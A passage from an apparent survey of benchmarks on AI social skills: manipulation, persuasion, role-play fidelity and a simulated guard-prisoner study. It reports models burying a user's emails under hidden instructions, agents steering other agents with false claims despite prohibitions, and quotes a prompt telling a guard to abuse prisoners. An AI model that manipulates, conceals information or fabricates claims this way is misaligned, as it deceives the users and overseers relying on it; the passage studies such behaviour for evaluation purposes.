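That conclusion may be too strong. With six models, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.45, so the individual figures mean very little. The five scores also measure different things. Sales counts misleading answers, but Debate measures whether an argument worked, which depends on skill. Village measures selfishness, which doesn't require misleading anyone. The Committee score comes from a private rating that the agent gives before the discussion starts, when the agent hasn't yet influenced anybody. A model could have a stable tendency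 to mislead people and still rank differently on these five scores.

The finding about what drives manipulation is more useful for designing tests. When agents misrepresented facts, as in Sales, task difficulty mattered most. When they misrepresented their own plans or took a manipulative action, instructions or penalties mattered most. Zaman and colleagues had predicted that Inbox would follow the second pattern, and it did: instructions had about six times the effect of difficulty. However, the difference between the two groups of tasks was not statistically significant (p = 0.106), because the comparison included only a few environments.

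Inbox also shows why testing with one set of instructions isn't enough. The agent sorts a user's email under a hidden instruction to keep certain messages out of sight. The score is how much more often it buries those messages than others. Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero under almost every condition. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.72 when the prompt permitted manipulation and still 0.20 when the prompt forbade it. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher when the prompt only encouraged self-interest (0.06) than when it openly permitted manipulation (about zero). The difference is small, but a test using only the prompt that permitted manipulation would have found little or no manipulation by GPT-5.5.

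## Reading a person, arguing well and changing a mind

Understanding a person, arguing well and changing that person's mind are different things. In the bicycle sale, Mara might correctly guess that Theo worries about repairs, but answer him with a weak argument and lose the sale. Or she might misread him completely and list ten facts about the bicycle, one of which happens to convince him. Persuasion is a good test of social intelligence only if success depends on understanding, and several recent studies measure understanding, argument and persuasion separately to find out whether it does.

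### Forecasting a reply and picking the winner

On ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, took 200 real threads from the forum and kept two replies from each, one that earned a delta and one that didn't. They built two tasks from them:

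- Forecasting. The model reads the post and one reply, then predicts the belief, emotion and intent in the poster's next message, which it can't see. Each question has four options. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the options after reading the hidden message.
- Choosing. The model reads the post and both replies and rates how persuasive each one is from 1 to 4, with no ties allowed. It is right if it gives the higher rating to the reply that earned the delta.

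| | Belief, % | Emotion, % | Intent, % | Choosing, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 59.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, no reasoning | 80.5 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.0 | 39.8 | 75.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, no reasoning | 71.8 | 35.8 | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| Gemma-27B | 60.0 | 25.8 | 64.5 | 71.0 |
| Best person | 85.0 | 65.0 | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| Average person | 70.0 | 60.0 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
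| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best model at forecasting but ranked fifth at choosing. Gemma-27B did no better than chance on emotions but chose almost as well as Sonnet. DeepSeek-V4-Pro forecast better than the two older DeepSeek models but chose worse than both. Across all 15 model set-ups, the rank correlation between choosing and the average forecasting score is about 0.58. It rises to about 0.74 without DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so that one model accounts for much of the apparent separation between the two skills. Larger models also tend to do better at both tasks, which could produce a correlation even if choosing didn't depend on forecasting.

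The human scores are too rough to show whether models have overtaken people. Only three people took part, all computer science students. Each made 20 choices and answered 40 forecasting questions of each type. They got 8, 13 and 15 of the choices right. Qwen's one-point lead over the best of them is smaller than the difference a single question makes to a person's score.

A bigger problem is that a model can often choose correctly without understanding anyone. The winning replies were 56% longer on average, and always picking the longer reply is correct 65.5% of the time. A simple statistical model using length and other surface features reached 68%. With 200 threads, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about six points, so most of the models aren't clearly better than picking the longer reply.

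Zamani and colleagues checked this by removing the 33 threads where the winning reply was about five or more times as long as the other. Qwen3.5-397B's score fell from 76% to 71.3%. The length rule, which was right on all 33, would fall further, to 58.7%. So the best model picks up on more than length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 58.1%, about the same as the length rule.

The intent questions also have a surface cue, because the right answer was the option least similar in wording to the conversation 49.2% of the time. A program that always picked that option would score almost twice as well as guessing. Zamani and colleagues say surface matching doesn't help, but they cite as evidence a program that picked the most similar option, which got only 11.8% right.

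PERSO also asks models to choose a reply, not to write one, so it doesn't test whether they could persuade the poster themselves.

Judging replies one at a time is much harder. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from the same forum but showed eight models each reply alone. The models had to play the poster and decide whether the reply had changed their view. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

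Comparing two replies cancels out any general tendency to accept or reject arguments, and these tendencies were large. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly erred by accepting replies that had failed, but when it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it mostly rejected replies that had worked.

People and models also responded to different things. Replies that added new content did better with people and worse with models. Purely emotional appeals changed 42% of people's views but 24% of models', although that figure comes from only about 60 replies. The models agreed with each other much more than with people. Persuasion tests that use a model as the persuadee may therefore reward understanding what persuades models.

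### Sounding persuasive and winning by the rules

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* separates how persuasive a debater sounds from how well it argues. Its debating platform, PERSUASIO, applies a formal theory of persuasion dialogues:

1. One speaker opens with a single-sentence claim about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare, and the other argues against it.
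2. A model labels each sentence as one of six moves: making a claim, asking why, giving a reason, asking a question, conceding or retracting.
3. The platform keeps a list of the statements each speaker is committed to.
4. A speaker loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. If nobody has lost after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes in debates with a person, the result is a draw.

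The debaters were 13 computer science students and three models: GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model debated alone, as a team of agents, and as a team that could look up arguments in a database. Of the 192 debates, 144 were between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between people.

A crowd of 3,234 people compared short excerpts from different debates and said which speaker was more persuasive. A statistical model similar to Elo then ranked all 22 debaters twice, once from the crowd's votes and once from the debate results.

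| Debater | Crowd rank | Formal rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with database | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, team with database | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, alone | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium, alone | 8 | 2 |
| Student with the best formal rank | 15 | 1 |
| Student with the worst crowd rank | 22 | 10 |
| Average of the 9 model set-ups | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Average of the 13 students | 16.0 | 13.9 |

The crowd ranked all nine model set-ups above every student. In the formal ranking, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. The models did worse on formal argument than on sounding persuasive, but they still ranked higher than the students on average, and students filled the bottom eight places.

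Among the models, the two rankings almost seem to run in opposite directions, with a rank correlation of about −0.37 across the nine set-ups, though nine is too few to rule out chance. The two set-ups the crowd liked best ranked lowest under the formal rules. Extra agents and a database may add noticeable polish and detail without making the argument harder to defeat.

However, the formal ranking is a questionable measure of logic. A debater loses only by giving up, and each model in effect decides whether it has done so. A stubborn debater with bad arguments could therefore rank above a reasonable one who concedes an opponent's good point. Mistral Medium's high rank is especially doubtful because it never debated a person.

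Neither ranking shows whether anyone changed their mind. Other research suggests that sounding persuasive is a poor guide to actually changing minds. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which people rated models that shared their opinions as the most persuasive, yet those models changed opinions the least. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

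de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, argue that models can debate convincingly without understanding the debate. After 28 debates with GPT-4 Turbo, which followed a set of debating rules, 11% of participants said they had changed their minds. Four other models then graded the debates and often disagreed with professional annotators. The annotators called 24% of debates a draw, but GPT-4o called only 2% a draw. On average, the models named as winner the player to whom they had given more points only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for people.

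The models that graded the debates weren't the ones that took part in them, though, so the study doesn't show that the same model can persuade people without understanding how. Agreement among the annotators on who won was also only 0.41.

### Persuading someone without finding out what they want

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a persuader needs to understand the persuadee. In its game, the persuader has to get a target to choose proposal A out of three. The target initially prefers C because it lacks some of the facts, but would choose B if it knew them all. To win, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and hold back two others.

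Which facts matter depends on what the target knows and values. The persuader can see this information in one version of the task and has to ask for it in the other. AgentSense's questions about private facts also test whether an agent can find something out, but in this task the agent must then use what it learns.

Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, two help, two spoil the plan and five make no difference. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, with repeats allowed, its chance of winning is

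P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both spoiling facts, and the bracket is the chance that both helpful facts then come up. The result peaks at 7.5% when n is 6.

Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, on three kinds of target:

| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, visible | People, visible |
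|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that responds only to relevant facts | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People told what to value | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

With the program as its target, o3 did well when it could see the target's knowledge and values, but no better than chance when it had to find them out. It asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 compared with 6.1 per game) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 compared with 2.5). But with human targets, whose knowledge and values were also hidden, it won about half the time.

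With people who had been told what to value, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game, so learning to ask questions does not explain its result. Moore and colleagues found that the program, given the same facts, would have chosen o3's proposal only 2% of the time, while the people chose it 51% of the time.

The people weren't just being foolish, since their choices were never worse for them than the program's and were better in 19% of games. People volunteered what they wanted, and when two proposals looked equally good, they could go along with the persuader, while the program stuck with its first choice. A cooperative human target makes persuasion easier, so a model can succeed without being good at finding out what someone thinks.

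The result is weaker evidence of what o3 lacks. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that its failure against the program could come from weak planning or the program's unnatural silence rather than a poor grasp of minds. Some of the human results also rest on few games, including the 94%, which comes from only 18.

Newer models may do better, too. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan actions that give other agents particular beliefs, without talking to them. The most recent models completed many of these tasks but did worse when the belief had to be false.

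### How much the facts do

If persuaders don't need to discover what someone thinks, something else must be changing people's minds. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) looked for it in conversations where an AI argues against a conspiracy theory the person believes. In two experiments with 2,193 people, they removed possible causes one at a time. They told people the AI wanted to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies, and replaced the conversation with a single message.

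None of these changes reduced the effect much; only telling the AI to persuade without evidence or arguments did. Larger changes in belief were associated with factual argument, not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy.

Understanding the person is still relevant, because participants had written down why they believed the theory, and even the single message answered those reasons. But finding a fact that contradicts a stated reason takes less social skill than working out what someone has left unsaid.

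Political persuasion shows a similar pattern. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conditions that led models to make more checkable claims also tended to change opinions more, with a correlation of 0.76, although the uncertainty was large (0.05 to 0.99). Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with elite debaters and found that the AI wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When they limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero.

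If an AI loses its advantage when it has to write like a human, that advantage probably didn't come from reading people better. The AI may still read people as well as the expert debaters do, so the experiment can't show that it lacks the skill. Comparing how far two persuaders move opinions can show which one understands people better only if both can supply similar amounts of information.

### The same persuader with different targets

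A persuasion score also depends on the target. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told models to influence other models and measured the targets' behavior rather than their stated beliefs. In one setting, two AI agents share a forum while working on a research problem, and one tries to steer the other in an unproductive direction. A model judge decides whether the target substantially changed course.

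Instructions to persuade raised the share of targets that changed course by 21 percentage points on average. The effect was over 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 persuaded another copy of itself, while GPT-5.4 and several other persuaders had little or no detectable effect. The effect was statistically significant in only 12 of the 23 pairings. In a group of settings where the target had to approve a proposal, it was significant in 29 of 50 combinations of persuader, target and setting, and no model was consistently the best persuader.

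Single pairings had too few runs to reliably detect effects smaller than about 13 to 25 points, so a missing effect doesn't always mean that the target resisted. Successful persuasion wasn't always honest. In the approval settings, 57% of the runs contained a false claim, even though the instructions forbade making things up. The average effect was similar without those runs, so false claims don't explain all of the success.

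In negotiations over a meeting time, the effect of persuasion depended on the target. Persuaders got their preferred time in 36% of runs when instructed to persuade, compared with 3% without that instruction, but another 35% of the instructed runs ended with no meeting. Most of these failures involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, which tended to offer a compromise that the persuader rejected. Trying to persuade made the outcome worse for the persuader in five of six pairings with Sonnet as the target, and better in seven of twelve with the other two targets. A socially intelligent persuader would have noticed that Sonnet was willing to compromise and accepted the offer.

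## Testing whether an agent stays in its role

Role-play evaluations measure fidelity, which is how closely an agent's behavior matches its profile. In a persuasion test, the character an agent plays matters only if it helps to change someone's mind. SOTOPIA's believability score roughly measures fidelity, but other benchmarks test it in much more detail.

### What the tests score

Most tests score some mixture of four things. In the bicycle sale, they would be:

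- knowledge: Mara knows how a hospital ward runs but not how to rebuild a gear hub
- style: she talks bluntly
- values: her decisions follow from what she cares about
- consistency over time: she is still recognizably Mara after 20 turns

In their survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026) write that characters' personalities tend to drift or even collapse in long conversations. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025), models with an assigned persona were more consistent when the task was more structured and they had more context, so an interview with set questions may show a character at its most stable.

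An agent's style can also hide its failure to reflect its character's values. According to *Beyond Recall* (2026), a system can keep up a character's voice without ever correctly predicting what that character would decide.

### Interviews and re-enacted scenes

*PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses the interview format. GPT-4o generated 200 personas, chose settings to suit each one, and wrote ten questions per persona for each of five tasks, 10,000 in total. The tasks test what the persona would do, how it would justify an action, how it talks, whether it describes itself consistently, and whether it avoids toxic replies to provocative questions. Two model judges score each reply from 1 to 5, guided by a sample reply for each score.

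Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 tied for first at 4.51, but the much smaller Llama-3-8B scored 4.49, the same as GPT-4.1. Claude 3 Haiku came last with 3.64, mostly because it resisted taking on some personas. As in the persuasion tests, a low score can reflect refusal rather than inability. The toxicity task also rewards restraint regardless of the persona, so a model playing a cruel character loses points for answering cruelly, even though that fits the role.

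*CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has models re-enact scenes from 771 well-known books. One model plays every character in turn, writing their speech, their actions, and thoughts hidden from the other characters. A model judge compares the result with the original dialogue and takes off points for flaws in four areas: consistency with the storyline, humanlike behavior, fidelity to the character, and quality of the story. The original dialogue gives the judge a concrete reference, but a character could plausibly act in ways the author never wrote.

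Scenes with several turns can reveal role drift that single questions can't. In a CoSER scene from *ACTOR* (2026), two characters are supposed to discuss the design of a dome. The one called Tommaso, played by a small Qwen model, addresses himself by name. Both characters then describe almost the same handshake instead of talking about the dome. (Agents playing guards and prisoners can lose their roles too.)

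*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) reported CoSER scores for newer models on scenes from the original books: 65.9 out of 100 for GPT-5.4 and 35.2 for GPT-5-nano. That same month, *Beyond Recall* still listed 4.51 as the best published PersonaGym result.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on newer open models, using 211 characters of their own and GPT-4o as the judge. Their CoSER scenes were new, so the judge had no original dialogue for comparison, and the scores aren't comparable with GPT-5.4's. The last two columns show how much lower the models scored when playing immoral characters than when playing moral ones.

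| Model | PersonaGym (1 to 5) | CoSER (0 to 100) | Immoral characters, PersonaGym | Immoral characters, CoSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 4.68 | 23.6 | −0.20 | −6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.64 | 34.2 | −0.33 | −8.4 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 4.55 | 32.3 | −0.32 | −5.9 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 4.54 | 40.4 | −0.29 | −9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.46 | 22.1 | −0.35 | −6.0 |

OLMo came first on PersonaGym and second to last on CoSER, while DeepSeek came fourth on PersonaGym and first on CoSER. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.10. Five models are too few for a reliable figure, and the PersonaGym scores are very close together, but doing well in PersonaGym's interviews clearly doesn't guarantee doing well in CoSER's scenes.

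Whether a character was famous or invented made little difference to scores, so models don't seem to depend much on remembering a character. Whether the character was moral affected scores much more. The toxicity task could explain part of that gap on PersonaGym, but scenes with mostly immoral characters scored 17% to 24% lower on CoSER, which has no such task.

Safety training may partly explain why models play immoral characters less faithfully than moral ones. Jun and colleagues compared a model before and after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Its character fidelity score on CoSER fell from 13.4 to 7.0 for immoral characters but rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7, for moral ones.

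### Ordinary people in simulated scenes

*PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model plays ordinary people, which is hard to judge from how it plays villains and heroes from novels. Its 1,000 personas are based on people's blog posts, with names and other private details replaced. The model under test plays the protagonist, while Qwen3-32B plays the two or three other characters and runs the scene. After each round, Qwen3-32B checks whether the protagonist has shown their background, personality, values, interests and experiences, and it ends the scene once most of these have come up.

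Three model judges score the protagonist on eight qualities, including accurate knowledge, emotional expression and adaptability. If they disagree strongly, each one writes down its reasons and evidence, and a fourth model decides. GPT-5.1 had the highest average, 3.96 out of 5, but it was effectively tied with GPT-4.1 at 3.95, since the gap is small and each run used only ten personas.

The debate between judges adds less than Shi and colleagues suggest. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.683, compared with 0.669 for Qwen3-32B judging alone. Qwen3-32B alone agreed better with people on four of the eight qualities, although Shi and colleagues write that the debate did better on all eight. Qwen3-32B was also one of the models being tested, and it finished ahead of GPT-4o while serving on the panel of judges.

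The scoring may also favor talkative characters, because one of the eight qualities is the richness of the interaction. A reserved person might rightly reveal little about their values and experiences to two strangers.

### The right character at the wrong time

Characters in novels change, but a profile usually describes them as fixed. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent matches its character at a particular point in the story. It divides each change in a character, such as Harry Potter's move from punishing wrongdoers to forgiving them, into phases and asks the agent the same question at every phase. In one case, a former bully gets in touch after ten years and asks for help. A faithful agent refuses early in the story, hesitates in the middle and accepts near the end.

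The main test has 1,754 such situations from five books. Some come from the text, some are new events in the same world, and some move the character to another era. A model judge scores the action and the reasoning behind it from 1 to 100 against a reference for that phase. It also scores whether the replies change in the right direction over the whole story.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 52.4 when it received only the character's name and the chapter. The best of the usual aids, such as chapter summaries or retrieved passages, raised the score to 57.7, while a description of how the character had changed so far raised it to 62.4. The description helped most in situations far from the book. It beat the best other aid by 0.5 points on scenes from the text and by 7.7 points on situations set in another era, where there is no passage to look up.

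These gains partly result from the test's design, because the same automated process produced both the descriptions and the reference replies. An agent that receives the description learns which reading of the character the judge will use. Human readers checked the changes used in the evaluation. The content of the descriptions also matters, since giving the agent another character's description removed the benefit for two of the three models. But Song and colleagues acknowledge that theirs isn't the only defensible reading of each character.

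After a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on the scores for single phases, three judges agreed that its replies to single phases had improved. They disagreed about how well it portrayed the character's change over the whole story, with one judge seeing an improvement and the other two a decline. The model may have learned to give better individual replies without following the character's development any better.

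### Telling a faithful reply from a plausible one

All of these benchmarks rely on a judge noticing when a sensible reply doesn't suit the character. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly. In the easy set, the judge sees a reply paired with the right personality and with its opposite, such as high and low agreeableness. In the hard set, the judge compares a correct pairing with two near misses that confuse one trait with another, such as agreeableness with extraversion.

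GPT-5.4 scored the faithful pairing highest in 97% of the easy cases but only 45% of the hard ones, or 47% when it reasoned first. Li and colleagues attribute such errors to judges' preference for polite, fluent replies. If they are right, an agent that plays Mara courteously could score high on fidelity even though Mara is blunt in her profile.

Their alternative, PRISM, splits the judgment into three parts: what the reply is trying to do, how it treats the other person, and how it is worded. For each part, a model chooses between "fits the persona", "unclear" and "contradicts it". PRISM takes the probability that the model gives to the first option and averages the three:

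S = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃) / 3.

If a warm reply from Mara had probabilities of 0.8 for its aim, 0.1 for its treatment of Theo and 0.3 for its wording, it would score 0.4. The three probabilities would show that the main problem was her warmth toward Theo.

With the older open model Qwen2.5, PRISM got 68% of the hard cases right, well ahead of GPT-5.4, but most of that lead comes from how the test treats ties. GPT-5.4 gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5, so its scores often tied, and the test counted every tie for first place as an error. PRISM's probabilities almost never tie. On a measure that compares two candidates at a time and counts a tie as half right, PRISM scored 80.9% and GPT-5.4 79.1%.

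PRISM improved Qwen2.5's score on that measure, which was 71.7% when the model judged directly. A cheap model can therefore come close to a much stronger judge as long as its probabilities are accessible, but closed models often don't expose them. Some of the near misses may be acceptable replies, since a person can be both agreeable and outgoing.

### What a role does to the task

Giving a model a role can change both how it sounds and how well it does its work. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this by taking real conversations in which users had assigned a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist, and making a second version of each without the role. Both versions had the same task and checkable instructions, such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase. A simulated user then continued each conversation for three to five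 turns.

The table shows the effect of adding the role, in percentage points of each scale, for five of the eight models:

| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure | Following explicit instructions | Avoiding unsupported specifics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 | +0.9 |
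| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 | −0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 | −1.0 |

In one example, a model was asked for a way to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Adding "as a data scientist" to the request raised the score for expert depth from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. Instead of describing a generic prediction method, the model dealt with the shortage of septic patients in the data and warned that the usual fluids could harm someone with a brain injury.

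The drop in instruction following is better established than the gains, because a program checked it and it appeared in all eight models. Longer replies didn't explain it. The gains in depth and procedure also remained after adjustment for length and with other judges, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't show them. The small rise in unsupported specifics, often invented statistics or institutions, disappeared once Ji and colleagues adjusted for length.

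These roles are mostly professions, and the tasks aren't social. But a goal in SOTOPIA or AgentSense is also an instruction, so a detailed profile might distract an agent from its goal in a similar way.

### When a faithful character should miss the goal

A profile and a goal can also conflict. Suppose Mara's profile adds that she never lowers a price once she has named it. Theo offers 160 euros for the bicycle, below her asking price but enough to meet her goal. An agent that plays her faithfully refuses and loses the sale, while a second agent ignores the profile, thanks him warmly and takes the money.

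A judge using SOTOPIA's scale might give the faithful agent 0 for goal completion and 10 for believability, and the accommodating agent 10 for goal completion and 4 for believability. If their other scores are equal, the accommodating agent leads by 0.57 points in the average of all seven scores. If the judge likes the accommodating agent's friendly tone and gives that agent 8 for believability instead, the lead doubles to 1.14. A test that measured only fidelity to the role would rank the faithful agent first.

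The former bully in *ARCANE* presents the same problem. If Harry's agent had the goal of making peace, accepting the bully's request would earn a high goal score at any point in the story, but it would be out of character in the early chapters.

Scores on the two kinds of test can differ widely. Sun and colleagues found GPT-5.4 far ahead of GPT-5-nano on CoSER, but on SOTOPIA's hard scenes GPT-5.4 scored 0.300 and GPT-5-nano 0.310, on a scale adjusted to run up to 1. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model, adding written feedback to the usual numerical rewards raised its SOTOPIA score from 0.423 to 0.470 but lowered its CoSER score from 0.541 to 0.512. These results suggest that the tests measure partly different skills, but they don't show that playing a character well causes an agent to miss its goal.

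A failed sale is also weak evidence that the agent is staying in its role, because an agent that can't bargain would fail too. Running the same scene with a second profile would help distinguish these explanations. If the agent sells the bicycle when Mara is easygoing and refuses when she is stubborn, it is probably following the profile. If it fails both times, her stubbornness is probably not the reason.

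## Persuasion, abuse and deference between agents of unequal rank

Mara and Theo bargain as equals, and either can walk away. In a social hierarchy, one role has authority over another, so the weaker side may have to accept the stronger side's decisions. An agent that negotiates well with an equal may do badly with a boss, and a model that is polite in other scenes may mistreat someone it has power over.

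In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) tested both possibilities by having language models play a prison guard and a prisoner. Four studies from 2026 use other roles, mostly from working life, and look at how rank affects agents' judgments and the work they produce.

### The simulated prison

The setting comes from the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues had college students play guards and prisoners. The researchers ended the experiment early because the guards were abusing the prisoners. Campedelli and colleagues replaced the students with five open models: Llama 3 8B, Command R, Orca 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. In each conversation, the same model plays the guard and the prisoner as two separate agents.

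The guard's goal is always to keep control and prevent rebellion. The prisoner wants either an extra hour of yard time or the guard's help in escaping. The guard speaks first and last, with ten messages to the prisoner's nine. The prompts also vary the two personalities:

- The guard is abusive (one line reads "don't hesitate to abuse/humiliate the prisoner if needed"), respectful or blank. For a blank guard, the prompt leaves personality out.
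- The prisoner is rebellious, peaceful or blank.

Abusive and respectful guards meet both rebellious and peaceful prisoners, but a blank guard meets only a blank prisoner. Some prompts also contain one or both of two notices. One tells the agents that researchers want to replicate the Stanford experiment and may stop it if the agents behave indecently. The other warns that the conversation might become toxic.

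Campedelli and colleagues built 200 scenarios from five models, five personality pairings, two goals and four combinations of notices. They ran each scenario ten times, producing 2,000 conversations.

Two researchers from a group of 13 then read each conversation, without knowing the model or the personalities, and judged whether the prisoner had succeeded. They disagreed on the outcome in 19% to 32% of cases, depending on the model, and a third researcher settled these. Their rules generously counted a guard as persuaded for offering to ask a supervisor about setting the prisoner free, so a "success" may not mean that the guard agreed to the request.

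### Models that wrote both parts

Many conversations failed because of role drift. Mistral 7B broke role in 91% of its runs and Mixtral in 73%, so the researchers dropped both models. Orca 2 failed in 37% of runs, Llama 3 in 13% and Command R in 1.5%. These three remaining models produced 993 valid conversations.

In one Mistral conversation, the guard's first message contained a whole scene, with the guard's orders, the prisoner's replies and stage directions. By the second message, the prisoner had served his sentence and gone home. This resembles the SCRIPT mode that Zhou, Su and colleagues tested in SOTOPIA, where one model writes the whole dialogue. Cutting off each message where the other character's lines began might have made some of these runs usable. The 91% therefore mainly reflects Mistral 7B's failure to keep to its turn, and is weaker evidence about whether it could portray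 a guard.

Newer models seem to have less trouble. FBK's *I Want to Break Free!* (2026), an article from the institute where several of the researchers work, describes an expanded version of the study that adds GPT-4.1 as a sixth model and brings the total to 2,400 conversations. GPT-4.1 mostly kept to its role. The analysis still excluded Mistral 7B and Mixtral.

### Asking for yard time and asking to escape

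Prisoners won extra yard time far more often than they won an escape. With Llama 3, they got yard time in 65% of valid conversations and an escape in 3%. But most of Llama 3's prisoners never mentioned escaping, although the prompt gave it as their goal. The number of attempts below follows from the published percentages and the number of valid runs:

| | Llama 3 | Command R | Orca 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
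| Won yard time, % of valid runs | 65 | 51 | 23 |
| Won an escape, % of valid runs | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Never asked to escape, % of valid runs | 91 | 68 | 48 |
| Attempts to escape | 16 | 63 | 64 |
| Successful attempts | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Success per attempt, % | 37.5 | 16 | 12.5 |

Llama 3 has the lowest success rate over all valid runs but the highest per attempt. It made only 16 attempts, so its true per-attempt rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 61%. Its prisoners may also have asked mainly when the guard seemed friendly, so the rate might have been lower if all of them had asked. The same reversal appeared in the persuasion tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol rarely defended false claims but was very convincing when it did.

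Campedelli and colleagues suggest that the prisoners kept quiet because they recognized that an escape was unlikely. Safety training is another possible reason, since asking for help with an escape resembles what models learn to avoid. The label "not tried" does not distinguish between these explanations.

Most prisoners who persuaded the guard did so early. For Llama 3, 87% of the successful attempts to get yard time succeeded within the prisoner's first three messages. The researchers conclude that prisoners do best when they convince the guard as early as possible. However, a lenient guard would tend to agree early whatever the prisoner did, so the timing alone doesn't show that early pressure works.

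### Nine times the odds

Campedelli and colleagues used logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to find out what made persuasion succeed in the conversations where the prisoner attempted it. The prisoner's goal mattered most. Asking for yard time instead of an escape had an odds ratio of 9.31, which they describe as a 9.3 times higher likelihood of success.

It can't mean that. Llama 3's attempts to escape succeeded 37.5% of the time, and 9.3 times that is 349%. An odds ratio multiplies the odds, not the probability. To turn it back into a probability, use

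p₁ = OR × p₀ / (1 − p₀ + OR × p₀),

where p₀ is the starting probability and OR is the odds ratio. Starting from 37.5%, an odds ratio of 9.31 gives about 85%, or 2.3 times the original probability. Starting from Orca 2's 12.5%, it gives 57%, or 4.6 times. The regression pooled all three models, so these are illustrations and not the study's own estimates.

The personalities had large effects too. The last column shows what each odds ratio would mean if prisoners succeeded half the time when both agents had blank personalities:

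| Guard | Prisoner | Odds ratio | Chance of success, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful | Peaceful | 3.11 | 76% |
| Respectful | Rebellious | 1.87 | 65% |
| Abusive | Peaceful | 0.24 | 19% |
| Abusive | Rebellious | 0.22 | 18% |

An abusive guard cuts the odds of persuasion by 76% to 78%, which in this example lowers the probability by 62% to 64%. The two percentages are close only when persuasion is rare to begin with.

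FBK reports even larger figures from the expanded study. Yard time was "35 times more likely" to succeed than an escape, and an abusive guard reduced the prisoner's chances by 91%. These are probably odds ratios again, because about 17% of escape attempts succeeded across the three models in the first version, and 35 times that rate would exceed 100%. An odds ratio of 35 would raise 17% to 88%.

A guard prompted to be merciless would be out of character if it granted favors, so the finding that abusive guards give in less partly measures how well the model follows its profile. The effect of the prisoner's goal is harder to explain this way, because the guard's instructions are the same for both goals.

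### Abuse with and without an instruction

Campedelli and colleagues measured abuse with automated classifiers, without human review. They counted a message as toxic if the ToxiGen-RoBERTa classifier gave it a toxicity probability above 0.5. They used OpenAI's moderation tool in the same way for harassment and violence, and all three measures gave similar results.

Guards were more toxic than prisoners in nearly every setting. In the researchers' regression, an abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages in a conversation by 25 percentage points and a respectful one lowered it by 12, both compared with a blank guard. A rebellious prisoner raised it by 10 points and a peaceful one by 3.

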